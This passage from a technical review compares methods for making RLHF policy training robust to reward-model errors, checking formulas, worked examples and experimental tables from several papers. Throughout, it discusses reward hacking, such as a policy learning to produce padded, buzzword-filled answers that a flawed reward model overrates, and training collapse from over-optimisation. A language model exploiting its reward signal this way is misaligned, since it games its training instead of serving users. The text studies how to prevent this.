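The certificate also needs ε to be at least as large as the distance between the fitted and true heads. Ono and colleagues don't estimate this distance. They set ε to the q-quantile of the certified radii in each batch, trying values of q from 0.1 to 0.5. With q = 0.4, about 40% of the responses in every batch have radii below ε, however accurate the reward model is, and the method reverses their advantages. It can therefore reverse a response's advantage in one batch but not in another only because the other responses differ.

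The rule has a practical advantage over a fixed ε, which would need retuning for each reward model. Doubling the head doubles every score and every radius, but it also doubles ε, so the weights stay the same. Every radius equals ‖w‖ times the absolute value of a cosine, so the weights depend only on the angles.

In the worked example, q = 0.4 gives an ε of about 0.40. This leaves the true head outside the ball, so the certificate doesn't apply. The adjusted advantages are about 0.03, −0.83, 0 and 0, which is better than at ε = 0.5, where the true head is inside the ball but the update pushes the best response down. A setting can therefore work well in training even when the certificate doesn't apply, so good results don't show that the true reward was in the ball.

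Ono and colleagues present q as a way to control how accurate the reward model remains on the policy's responses, and in their runs higher values kept it more accurate. This supports tuning q, but it doesn't make ε an estimate of error. They chose q by the gold model's win rate, so a developer without a gold model would need another way to choose it.

### Errors in the rest of the network

Real reward models can have errors in any layer, and Ono and colleagues trained all the layers of theirs. To first order, the smallest change to the full set of parameters θ that flips the sign has length |A_j|/‖∇A_j‖, where the gradient is taken over θ. This gradient has one part for the head and one for the network that computes the features. The head's part is h_j − h̄. If G_j is the gradient of A_j with respect to the remaining parameters, then

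‖∇A_j‖² = ‖h_j − h̄‖² + ‖G_j‖².

The second term can't be negative, so the head radius is never smaller than the full radius, which is the first-order radius for all the parameters. The head radius can therefore overstate how safe a sign is. For response 4 in the example, the head radius is 1.2/3 = 0.40. If ‖G_j‖ were 4, the full gradient would have length 5, and the full radius would be 0.24. The full radius isn't a certificate either, because it is a first-order approximation and a neural network's output isn't linear in its parameters.

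If the head radius were too large by the same factor for every response, the quantile rule would cancel the error. But the rule needs the two radii to rank responses in a similar order, which the formula doesn't guarantee, so Ono and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They used a policy with one billion parameters, before any reinforcement learning, to sample eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They added random noise to the whole reward model ten times, with a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the typical weight in each block of parameters, and counted how often each advantage kept its sign. In a second test, they added noise to the numerical representation of the input text.

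The head radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of signs that survived noise in the whole model, and 0.67 with the share that survived noise in the input, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation for the whole model stayed stable as training changed the policy, both with Dr.GRPO and with SignCert-PO. The radius is thus a useful though far from perfect indicator of robustness to errors outside the head.

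These correlations depend only on the order of the radii, not their size. In a model with a billion parameters, a random change typically moves the advantage about 30,000 times less than the worst change of the same length, so an adversary may still easily flip a sign that random noise leaves unchanged.

The size of the advantage may also explain much of the correlation, because a large advantage resists every kind of noise. When Ono and colleagues sorted responses by weight and split them into tenths, the average size of the advantage varied strongly across the tenths, while the average distance from the group's features changed little. The correlations don't show how much dividing by that distance adds.

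A robust sign can still be wrong, because a reward model that consistently favours lists will still favour them under noise. Agreement with the gold model is therefore the more relevant test, and responses with larger radii also had the right sign more often on that test, which supports giving them more weight. Reversing the updates for responses with small radii needs stronger evidence, because it corrects more signs than it spoils only if more than half of them were wrong. An increase in agreement with radius doesn't show that agreement is below 50% for those responses.

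Ono and colleagues also report that the reward model's signs differed from the gold model's less often during SignCert-PO training than during Dr.GRPO training. This suggests that the policy stayed among responses that the reward model scores more accurately. The comparison uses the signs before adjustment, so it doesn't test the reversals.

### From the sign to the change in probability

The certificate covers the sign of an advantage but not its size. A certified response could have a true advantage of 0.1 and a measured one of 10, which would make the update far too large. As Ono and colleagues acknowledge, an error in the size of one response's advantage can also give another response in the group an advantage with the wrong sign. In the worked example, the reward model correctly scores response 3 at 1. That response's advantage has the wrong sign only because the model overrates response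 4 by 2 points, which raises the group's mean from 0.9 to 1.4.

The sign of a response's advantage also doesn't determine whether its probability rises because, as explained earlier, updates for similar responses affect that probability too. This similarity depends on the policy's parameters, but the certified radius uses the reward model's features, so it can't account for the effect.

The other responses can also cancel a mistaken reversal. Suppose that the four responses in the worked example are the only ones the policy can give, that they are equally likely, and that training can adjust each one's probability separately. Each log-probability then changes in proportion to the response's adjusted advantage minus the group's average of −0.25. These differences are 0.14, −0.44, 0.35 and −0.05, so all four probabilities move in the right direction. Response 1 becomes more likely even though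 its adjusted advantage is negative.

Responses in a language model share parameters, so updating one can change the probabilities of others in harmful ways. Deng and colleagues trace the falling probability of correct answers to tokens in wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those in the correct ones. They weaken the penalty on those tokens, which a single weight for the whole response can't do. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) adds that wrong answers do more damage when the model assigns them low probability. Mistakenly reversing a response's update therefore risks lowering the probability of good responses that resemble it.

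Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that reward errors on responses with a low enough initial probability hardly affect the trained policy over a fixed training time. Some errors help. A mediocre response that the policy gives much more often than the best one can absorb probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and scoring it too low prevents this. In the worked example, response 3 has a true advantage of 0.1 and response 1 has one of 1.1. If the policy started out giving response 3 far more often than response 1, the reward model's wrong sign for response 3 could speed up learning, and correcting it could slow learning down. Counting correct signs is therefore an incomplete measure of how good an update is, although the proofs cover only a single prompt and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from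 the normalising constant.

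## Weighting responses by how reliable their rewards are

One badly overrated response can give good responses in the same group negative advantages. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a short, useful answer at 8 and a long answer full of bold type and repeated buzzwords at 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. To reduce this effect, Pan and colleagues estimate how noisy each score is and shrink the advantages of the responses with the noisiest scores. The sign-based weight in the last section depends instead on how far the reward model would have to change to reverse an advantage's sign.

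### A weight from the width of an interval

The noise estimate comes from the width of the conformal interval described earlier. Pan and colleagues treat each score as the true reward plus independent noise. For 90% intervals, they set the variance of that noise to

n_j = (width of interval j / 1.645)².

The scores in a group vary partly because the responses differ in quality and partly because of noise. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores leaves an estimate S of the real variation. If the result is negative, they set it to zero, and they always add a tiny constant so that S is positive. The new advantage is

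Ã_j = [S/(S + n_j)] · (r_j − mean)/√S.

The factor in square brackets is a standard statistical correction. Suppose the true rewards and the noise are both Gaussian, and the true rewards vary around the group's mean with variance S. The best estimate of how far response j's true reward lies from the mean is then the observed distance times S/(S + n_j). The correction pulls uncertain scores toward the mean from both sides, so a response with an uncertain low score is penalised less, whereas a pessimistic method would lower that score further.

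The constant 1.645 appears to be a mistake. A 90% interval for a Gaussian reaches 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 makes the noise variance four times too large.

### The example recomputed

Pan and colleagues don't give the interval widths or the other two scores in their example. Those two scores must add up to 8, and the values 5.5 and 2.5 reproduce the published advantages. The table shows how the four advantages depend on the width of the padded answer's interval if the three ordinary answers have intervals 2 points wide.

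| Width for the padded answer | Useful answer (8) | Third answer (5.5) | Fourth answer (2.5) | Padded answer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no weights | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 | 1.66 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.52 | −0.96 | 1.63 |
| 16 | −0.21 | −0.74 | −1.37 | 0.42 |
| 21 | −0.40 | −1.41 | −2.61 | 0.10 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wide interval reduces the padded answer's advantage, as intended. But the useful answer still has a negative advantage, because Pan and colleagues keep the ordinary mean of 9. The penalty on the useful answer also grows as the padded answer's advantage shrinks. At a width of 22, the estimated noise exceeds the variance of the scores, so the group contributes almost nothing to training.

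One remedy is to estimate the mean with a weighted average that uses the same factors S/(S + n_j). Under the statistical model behind the weight, this is the best estimate when some scores are noisier than others. At a width of 16, the average is 6.2 and the useful answer's advantage becomes 0.39, still below the padded answer's 0.53. At a width of 21, the useful answer's advantage is 1.03 and the padded answer's is 0.13.

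The method works better when all the responses in a group are equally uncertain. The new advantages then equal GRPO's multiplied by √(1 − f), where f is the share of the scores' variance that comes from noise. If noise makes up 90% of the variance, the advantages shrink to about a third. This corrects the problem described earlier, that GRPO weights tiny gaps as heavily as large ones. Pan and colleagues say their formula reduces to standard GRPO in this case, but the multiplier varies from prompt to prompt.

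The interval's width also reflects disagreement among raters. If half of them love a response and half dislike it, the interval is wide and the method gives the response a low weight, even when the reward model predicts its average rating perfectly.

Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they did not train a policy with it. The experiments described earlier used only fixed datasets, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. The example of the four answers is therefore their only illustration of how the weights change an update, and they report no measured comparison with GRPO to support it.

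### Policy filtration

An older method, from *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), needs no uncertainty estimate for each response. Zhang, Shen and colleagues had a policy write ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a benchmark with automatic tests. They grouped programs with similar rewards and calculated what share of each group passed the tests. Over ten repetitions, this share varied less for groups with high or low rewards than for groups with moderate ones.

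Some of this difference would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. If each program has a 50% chance of passing, the pass rate in a group of 25 varies by about 10 percentage points by luck alone, compared with 6 points if each has a 90% chance.

Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward, and passes only some of them on to PPO. They compared three filters:

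- *Best-of-N* always keeps the top response.
- *Best-random* keeps the top response half the time and a random other response the rest of the time.
- *Best-worst* keeps the top response half the time and the bottom one the rest of the time.

To choose a filter, the researchers measured how well the rewards predict actual scores, using R². For the policy before reinforcement learning, R² was 0.89 without a filter, 0.45 with best-of-N, 0.92 with best-random and 0.95 with best-worst. The order was the same for two policies from later in training.

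R² also rises when rewards are more spread out, so a higher R² doesn't mean that the remaining rewards have smaller errors. If the errors have a variance of 1, R² is 0.5 when the rewards also have a variance of 1, and 0.8 when their variance is 4. Best-worst spreads the rewards out by picking the extremes, and best-of-N bunches them together, so the filters would probably rank in this order even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also calculated R² from the averages of groups with similar rewards, which hides most errors on single responses.

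Training results are better evidence, because the benchmarks check answers without using the reward model. With 7-billion-parameter models, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 7.9% on HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP (another set of Python problems), and 10.0% on a benchmark they built from 160 competition problems. They also report gains on two sets of school mathematics problems in Chinese.

In the example of the four answers, best-worst would keep the padded answer and the one that scored 2.5. Dropping the useful answer prevents it from getting a negative advantage, but the policy still learns to pad. The filter assumes extreme rewards are reliable, but a policy that exploits the reward model also produces extreme rewards. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), published a month later, filters by estimated uncertainty instead, so it can drop a response with a very high score. Pan and colleagues'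 weights gradually reduce a response's influence as its reward becomes less certain, instead of either keeping or dropping it.

### The SoftmaxGRPO noise bound

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, limit the effect of noise without estimating it for each response. They give each of the K responses in a group a share

s_j = exp(r_j/τ) / Σ exp(r_k/τ),

and set its advantage to K·s_j − 1. The shares add up to 1, so the advantages add up to zero. A low temperature τ gives most of the total to the highest-scoring responses.

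If every reward contains an error of at most δ in either direction, each share changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/τ). The proof is the same as for the earlier limit on how far reward errors can distort the optimal policy, with τ in place of β. Hernandez and colleagues state the bound for right-or-wrong rewards with a small error added, but the proof works for any rewards.

The table gives the largest possible factor for rewards between 0 and 1.

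| Largest error δ | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 403 | 7.39 | 1.82 |

Hernandez and colleagues use temperatures (τ) of 0.1 and 0.3, at which the bound is useful only for small errors. Raising the temperature tightens the bound but weakens training. With eight responses per group, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.8% at τ = 0.1 to 61.1% at τ = 1.

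Write g_j for ∇log π(y_j), as before. The bound on the shares implies that noise changes the group's update by at most

(exp(2δ/τ) − 1) · Σ s_j·‖g_j‖.

This compares the noisy update with the update the same rewards would give without noise, but it doesn't show that the noise-free update is right. In some experiments, Hernandez and colleagues reward text that resembles a reference answer. If such a reward favours copied phrases, the noise-free update teaches the policy to copy, and so does an update that differs from it only slightly.

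For a learned reward model, nobody knows δ, and it may be large. Suppose we divide the scores in Pan and colleagues' example by 20, so that the padded answer scores 1, and suppose it deserves only 0.1. Then δ is at least 0.9, and the factor at τ = 0.1 is about 66 million. Independent errors that average zero do less harm because their main effects cancel out over many groups. But the errors behind reward hacking follow a pattern that the policy learns to exploit.

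A small change in a share can reverse the sign of an advantage. With eight responses, a share of 0.13 gives an advantage of 0.04, but dividing that share by 1.22 lowers the advantage to −0.15. The bound guarantees the sign only when the share differs from 1/K by a factor of more than exp(2δ/τ).

SoftmaxGRPO can also make a large error worse. With the rescaled scores and τ = 0.1, the padded answer gets an advantage of 2.99 and the other three get between −0.99 and −1.00. The method then penalises the useful answer almost as much as the worst one. This follows from the method's objective, which in large groups is to maximise log E[exp(r/τ)], the optimistic rule that an earlier section contrasted with pessimism.

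The method nevertheless did better than GRPO when rewards were noisy. Hernandez and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models with the text-similarity reward, and changed only how they computed the advantages. Accuracy on GSM8K was 71.0%, against 64.0% for GRPO, and a language model's ratings of poems averaged 68.0, against 54.6. They didn't vary the amount of noise, so these results don't test the bound. The gains may have come from a change in which prompts contribute most. On GSM8K, prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time contributed 36.4% of the total gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO.

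### Expected update and variance

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, work out which changes to the advantages alter the expected update and which alter only its variance. They assume that every response is right or wrong, with a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a given prompt, and let the advantage be c·(r − b), where c and b may depend on p. The baseline drops out of the expected update, as explained earlier, which leaves

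E[c·(r − b)·∇log π(y)] = c·∇p.

The factor c determines how much each prompt counts. It equals 1 for Dr.GRPO and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, so under GRPO a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time have the same c. With large groups and τ = 0.1, SoftmaxGRPO's c is nine times as large for the harder prompt as for the easier one.

The baseline does affect the variance. The best choice is the average reward weighted by the squared length of each response's gradient:

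b* = E[r·‖∇log π(y)‖²] / E[‖∇log π(y)‖²].

Suppose half the responses are correct, and the squared length is on average twice as large for wrong responses as for correct ones. The best baseline is then 1/3. Using the average reward of 1/2 instead makes the mean squared length of the gradient estimate only 12.5% larger.

The analysis doesn't cover weights based on reliability. Decugis and colleagues require that the advantages depend only on the group's rewards, so two correct responses in the same group always get the same advantage. A reliability weight v(y) can differ between them. If we hold the weights fixed, the expected update becomes

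E[v(y)·(r − b)·∇log π(y)] = ∇E[v·r] − b·∇E[v].

The last term is zero for every policy only if all the weights are equal. Otherwise the baseline affects the direction of the expected update as well as its variance.

For example, suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, each with a reward of 1, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. Neither response is better, so the policy should not change. With b = 1, it doesn't. With b = 0, the weighted rewards are 1 and 0.5, so training favours the first response. With b = 2, they are −1 and −0.5, so training favours the second. The baseline matters in the same way in Pan and colleagues' example, where replacing the ordinary mean of 9 with the weighted mean of 6.2 gave the useful answer a positive advantage.

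Policy filtration also changes the expected update, because Zhang and colleagues train on the filtered responses as if the policy had produced them in those proportions.

Correcting a reward model's errors requires changing the expected update. A reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so a method that only reduces the variance would move the policy more reliably in the wrong direction. A weight improves the expected update only if it is low for the responses whose errors do harm. If the errors were pure noise, drawn anew each time a response was scored, the unweighted update would already be right on average, and unequal weights would reduce variance but add bias.

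Unequal weights can also keep the advantages from adding up to zero. In the table above, they add up to −1.90 when the padded answer's interval is 16 wide. Using a simplified model of a language model's last layer, Decugis and colleagues show that when the total is negative, lowering the probability of the sampled tokens slightly raises the scores of all the tokens that no response used. Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales the step for each parameter, so these tiny increases can become as large as the other steps. The policy then shifts toward tokens that it rarely produces. Using the weighted mean avoids this because the advantages then add up to zero.

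### A certified reward in medicine

Outside language models, an error bound can serve as a weight with a finite-sample guarantee. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, learn rules for choosing between two treatments. They build on outcome weighted learning, an older method that treats this choice as a classification problem. It looks for a rule that agrees with the treatments patients received, giving more weight to patients who did well.

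Their version allows for outcome scores that are too optimistic. Each patient has an observed reward R between 0 and 1 and an error limit U, and the method assumes that the true reward is never below R − U. In its simplest form, a patient's weight is

max(R − U, 0) / (probability of receiving that treatment).

In a trial that assigns the treatments equally often, a patient with R = 0.9 and U = 0.6 has a weight of 0.6. A patient with R = 0.7 and U = 0.1 has a weight of 1.2, because their good outcome is more certain. The average weight over all patients, counting those whose treatment doesn't match the rule as zero, estimates the rule's *certified value*, a lower limit on the average true reward if doctors followed the rule.

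A rule that fits the trial's patients too closely may do worse on new ones, so the guarantee includes a correction. Let Q be a distribution from which doctors would draw a rule at random, and let Q₀ be a distribution chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − q, the following holds for every Q at once:

true value of Q ≥ estimated certified value − k·[(KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + log(1/q))/(c·n) + c/8].

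Here n is the number of patients, c is a positive constant chosen in advance, and k = 2/p_min − 1, where p_min is the smallest probability with which the trial assigned either treatment. With 1,000 patients, equal assignment, a KL divergence of 5, q = 0.05 and c = 0.25, the correction is 0.19. This is a large deduction on a scale from 0 to 1, but it shrinks as the trial grows.

Ishikawa and Tamano tested the method on a trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. Their error limit, U, covered uncertainty about how much weight to give death, dialysis and worsening of the injury. The learned rule's certified value was 0.904, and setting U to zero gave the same value to three decimal places. Never sending an alert scored 0.905. The method helped much more in simulations where the errors were concentrated in particular treatments and patients, although those runs used exact error limits.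 If U is the same for both treatments, subtracting it usually doesn't change which one looks better. An error limit shared by every response to a prompt would likewise cancel in the advantages.

The guarantee is hard to transfer to language models for two reasons. U must hold for every patient, whereas a 90% conformal interval may miss one rating in ten. The correction also grows as p_min falls, and a language model gives most responses a tiny probability, so the bound would usually be useless.

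### When a wrong reward looks reliable

All these weights can fail when a wrong reward shows no sign of being unreliable. Suppose Pan and colleagues' reward model has learned to reward padding and assigns little uncertainty to its score, so the padded answer's interval is only 2 wide. Correcting the error would take new evidence, such as ratings of padded answers. The table compares what each method needs, what it guarantees, and how it handles such a score. For SoftmaxGRPO, the table uses the rescaled scores and τ = 0.1.

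| Method | Input needed | Guarantee | Effect on a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval weights, Pan and colleagues | Numerical ratings, some held out for calibration | Average coverage of the intervals, but nothing about the update | The padded answer's advantage is 1.63, almost the same as with GRPO |
| Policy filtration, Zhang and colleagues | Rewards for several responses, and some true scores to choose a filter | None | Best-worst keeps the padded answer because it ranks first |
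| SoftmaxGRPO, Hernandez and colleagues | Rewards and a temperature, plus a limit on the errors for the bound | A limit on how much noise changes each share | The padded answer's advantage rises to 2.99 |
| Certified rewards, Ishikawa and Tamano | An error limit that holds in every case, and known treatment probabilities | A lower limit on true value, with a chosen probability | If U is too small, the error counts almost in full and the guarantee no longer applies |

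## What robust training does to stability and quality

Most of the direct evidence on whether weighting responses by the reliability of their scores improves the trained policy comes from one experiment. Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with four other methods on small models. SignCert-PO's largest effect was on stability. Ordinary training at one point produced a policy almost as good as SignCert-PO's, but then lost most of the improvement.

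### Measuring stability

Four measurements describe how stable a training run is.

- The *drop* is the policy's best win rate during training minus its final win rate.
- The *spread* is the standard deviation of the final win rate across runs with different random seeds.
- The *sign-error rate* is the share of responses whose advantages have opposite signs under the proxy and gold models.
- The *drift* is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

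The drop matters because a developer usually can't tell when quality peaks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without fresh labels for the kinds of response the policy is exploring. Evaluating the final policy is therefore a fairer test than evaluating the best one, unless the developer collects such labels.

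Stability doesn't guarantee quality. A policy that never changes has no drop or drift, but it also learns nothing. Drift is the weakest of the four signs because, as explained earlier, it is a poor indicator of reward hacking.

### How weights change a training run

Preventing an early update in the wrong direction can also prevent later ones. If training raises the probability of a response that the proxy overrates, later groups contain more responses like it, and the policy moves further from the data on which the proxy is accurate.

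Weights also have side effects. SignCert-PO moves each advantage toward zero, and sometimes past it, by ε times the response's distance from the group's average features. The adjusted advantages in a group therefore add up to

Σ Ã_j = ε·(D₋ − D₊),

where D₊ is the total distance for responses with positive advantages and D₋ is the total for those with negative ones. In the earlier example with four responses, ε is 0.5, D₊ is 4.41 and D₋ is 2.41, so the total is −1. If only one response scores above the mean, the total can't be negative. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so one response can't be farther from it than all the others combined. Likewise, if only one response scores below the mean, the total can't be positive.

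Decugis and colleagues tested positive and negative totals on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to write programs. Weakening the penalties on failed responses made the totals positive, and the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, collapsed. Doubling the penalties made the totals negative and raised the entropy, but the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts was 60.5%, compared with 62.5% for Dr.GRPO. A negative total can still help when entropy has fallen too far, and their method uses one in that case.

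Their experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, and the total adjusted advantage had the same sign in every group, whereas SignCert-PO's totals may partly cancel across groups. Ono and colleagues report neither these totals nor the entropy. A developer could remove the imbalance by subtracting each group's average adjusted advantage from every adjusted advantage in that group.

Shrinking all advantages by the same factor slows learning little under Adam, which largely cancels the change by rescaling each step by the recent size of the gradients. But if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the weights don't shrink it. Halving every advantage then has the same effect as doubling β, apart from the step size. Some of a weighting method's benefit could therefore come from a stronger KL penalty, so a fair comparison has to include ordinary training with larger values of β.

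### The experiment

Ono and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (116,000 training prompts) and following written instructions in AlpacaFarm (10,000). The policies were Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

For each summarisation prompt, the starting policy generated two responses and a gold model chose the better one. For AlpacaFarm, the researchers used three pairs per prompt. The gold model was Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, for the two smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The researchers then trained a proxy reward model, the same size as the policy, on these choices.

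The main comparison used groups of eight responses. Pythia policies trained for 2,000 steps and Qwen policies for 500. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's response to the dataset's reference response. Entries with ± give the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, and the others come from a single run.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
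|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.6 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 42.3 ± 4.0 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
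| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 | 72.0 ± 4.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 48.6 ± 2.1 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

SignCert-PO has the highest average in five of the six settings, but its lead is clear only on summaries with Pythia 1B and on AlpacaFarm with Qwen 1.5B. In the other three settings where it leads, it beats the next-best method by 1.2 to 2.9 points, no more than the typical variation between seeds. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen 3B, no method clearly improved on the starting policy.

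SignCert-PO's results also varied less between seeds than Dr.GRPO's in all six settings. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but the consistency suggests that the difference is real.

The outputs illustrate the low scores. For a Reddit post by a teenager who didn't know how to let a girl down, the ensemble-trained policy's summary repeated the word "help" over and over, and Dr.GRPO's was a string of fragments separated by slashes. SignCert-PO's summary gave the main facts but still ended in a run of short questions and a cry for help, so it only partly avoided the problem.

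SignCert-PO added almost nothing to the running time. On Pythia 1B, each training step took about 7.5 seconds with either SignCert-PO or Dr.GRPO, 9.9 seconds with BSPO and 10.9 seconds with AdvPO.

### Avoided collapse

For summaries with Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues also report the best win rate each method reached during training. They included DPO as well.

| Method | Best win rate | Final win rate | Drop |
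|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% | 3.1 |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% | 34.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% | 2.1 |

SignCert-PO finishes 39.0 points ahead of Dr.GRPO, but its peak is only 6.3 points higher. The other 32.7 points, about five-sixths of the final difference, come from avoiding the collapse. If a developer could stop Dr.GRPO at its peak, the policy would be 4.2 points worse than SignCert-PO's final policy. With three runs of each method, a gap of that size suggests a real improvement in quality but doesn't establish it.

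SignCert-PO was also more stable by other measures. Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell as the policy kept drifting, while SignCert-PO did at least as well with much less drift. SignCert-PO also had a lower sign-error rate. Averaged over training, the proxy ranked pairs of Dr.GRPO's responses in the same order as the gold model 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 62.8% for SignCert-PO.

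A stronger KL penalty (larger β) kept Dr.GRPO closer to the reference policy, but its peak gold reward stayed below SignCert-PO's. SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO at β = 0.005 and β = 0.01, but both methods collapsed at β = 0.001, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty.

SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr.GRPO didn't depend much on the group size. With four responses per group, SignCert-PO won 54.7% of comparisons and Dr.GRPO won 26.2%. With sixteen, SignCert-PO won 57.4% and Dr.GRPO won 23.2%.

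### How much the certified radius contributes

SignCert-PO weights each response by the size of its advantage and the distance of its features from the group's average. To see how much the size matters, Ono and colleagues tried a version that ignores the distance. It subtracts the same constant from the size of every advantage, which reverses the sign of any advantage smaller in size than the constant. On summarisation with Pythia 1B, this version reached 54.3 ± 2.5%, achieving 85% of SignCert-PO's improvement over Dr.GRPO. It also did better than BSPO and AdvPO.

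The full method's extra 5.7 points are about three standard errors, so the distance probably helps. But most of the benefit comes from reducing or reversing small advantages. None of the experiments set negative weights to zero, so we don't know how much the reversals contribute.

### When SignCert-PO does worse

For summaries with Qwen 1.5B, BSPO won 78.3% of comparisons, while SignCert-PO won 66.0%, slightly less than Dr.GRPO. Both figures are averages over three seeds, and the gap between them is far larger than the spread across seeds. On this model, raising the quantile q, which sets the share of responses with negative weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 steadily lowered SignCert-PO's win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%, even though the proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%. A policy can therefore learn too little even when it stays among responses that the proxy judges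 accurately.

With Pythia 1B, by contrast, the method needed a high q. Its win rate was 20.3% at q = 0.1 and 60.0% at q = 0.4, then fell to 53.4% at q = 0.5. Using Qwen's best q on Pythia would have brought no gain over Dr.GRPO, and using Pythia's best q on Qwen would have been about 7 points worse than Dr.GRPO.

More preference data changed the results again. The table shows win rates for Pythia 1B summaries. The first row averages three seeds, and each of the others comes from a single run.

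| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO, q = 0.2 | SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 | SignCert-PO, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 30.1% | 60.0% | 53.4% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 52.5% | 66.4% | 49.6% |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3% | 73.4% | 77.9% | 67.4% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | 43.0% | 49.2% |

With 2.3 million comparisons, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at all six values of q that Ono and colleagues tried. At q = 0.4 it had the lowest win rate of all, although the proxy was more accurate on its responses than in any other run with that much data. The researchers say the proxy had begun to overfit by this point. Overfitting doesn't explain why Dr.GRPO, trained against the same proxy, did better than it had with half the data. Their conclusion that SignCert-PO does no harm when the reward model is already reliable fits these results only if the overfitted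 proxy counts as unreliable.

Collecting more comparisons can also help more than changing the training method. With five times as many comparisons, Dr.GRPO's win rate on Qwen 1.5B rose from 66.9% to 94.5%, a larger gain than any robust method achieved on that model with the original data. A method that works with few labels is still useful when labels are expensive, which Ono and colleagues argue is usually the case.

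### How fair the comparison is

Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO, so they wrote their own versions from the papers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, BSPO kept improving throughout training and finished ahead of every competitor. In Ono and colleagues' comparison, BSPO is sometimes the best method and sometimes leaves the policy worse than it started. The two studies use different tasks and models, which could explain the discrepancy, but so could a flaw in the reimplementation.

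The ensemble's smaller reward models don't explain its worst result. With three full-sized reward models, it won 5.9% of comparisons on Pythia 1B, almost the same as before.

The researchers chose each method's settings by gold-model win rate on the same evaluation prompts they used for the reported results. They tried six values of q for SignCert-PO, four settings for AdvPO and three for BSPO. Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates every method's score, and more so for methods with more settings. This bias could explain a lead of one or two points, but not one of 39. The researchers didn't tune Dr.GRPO's KL penalty at all for the two larger policies.

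Some results are also less certain because they come from a single run. An earlier version of the paper reported only one run for each of the last four settings in the main table. Averaging Dr.GRPO over three seeds lowered its win rate by 4.4 to 5.7 points in three of those settings. The ensemble and BSPO still have only one run in each of the four settings, and AdvPO has only one run in two of them.

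The choice of gold model affects the size of the win rates more than the ranking. Ono and colleagues had Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model with no role in training, judge the Pythia 1B summaries again. Against human-written summaries, SignCert-PO won 43.7% of comparisons, AdvPO 25.1%, BSPO 21.9%, Dr.GRPO 13.3% and the ensemble 3.5%. The order is the same as with the original gold model, but Gemma 3 preferred the human-written summaries even to SignCert-PO's more often than not.

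### Retraining the reward model during training

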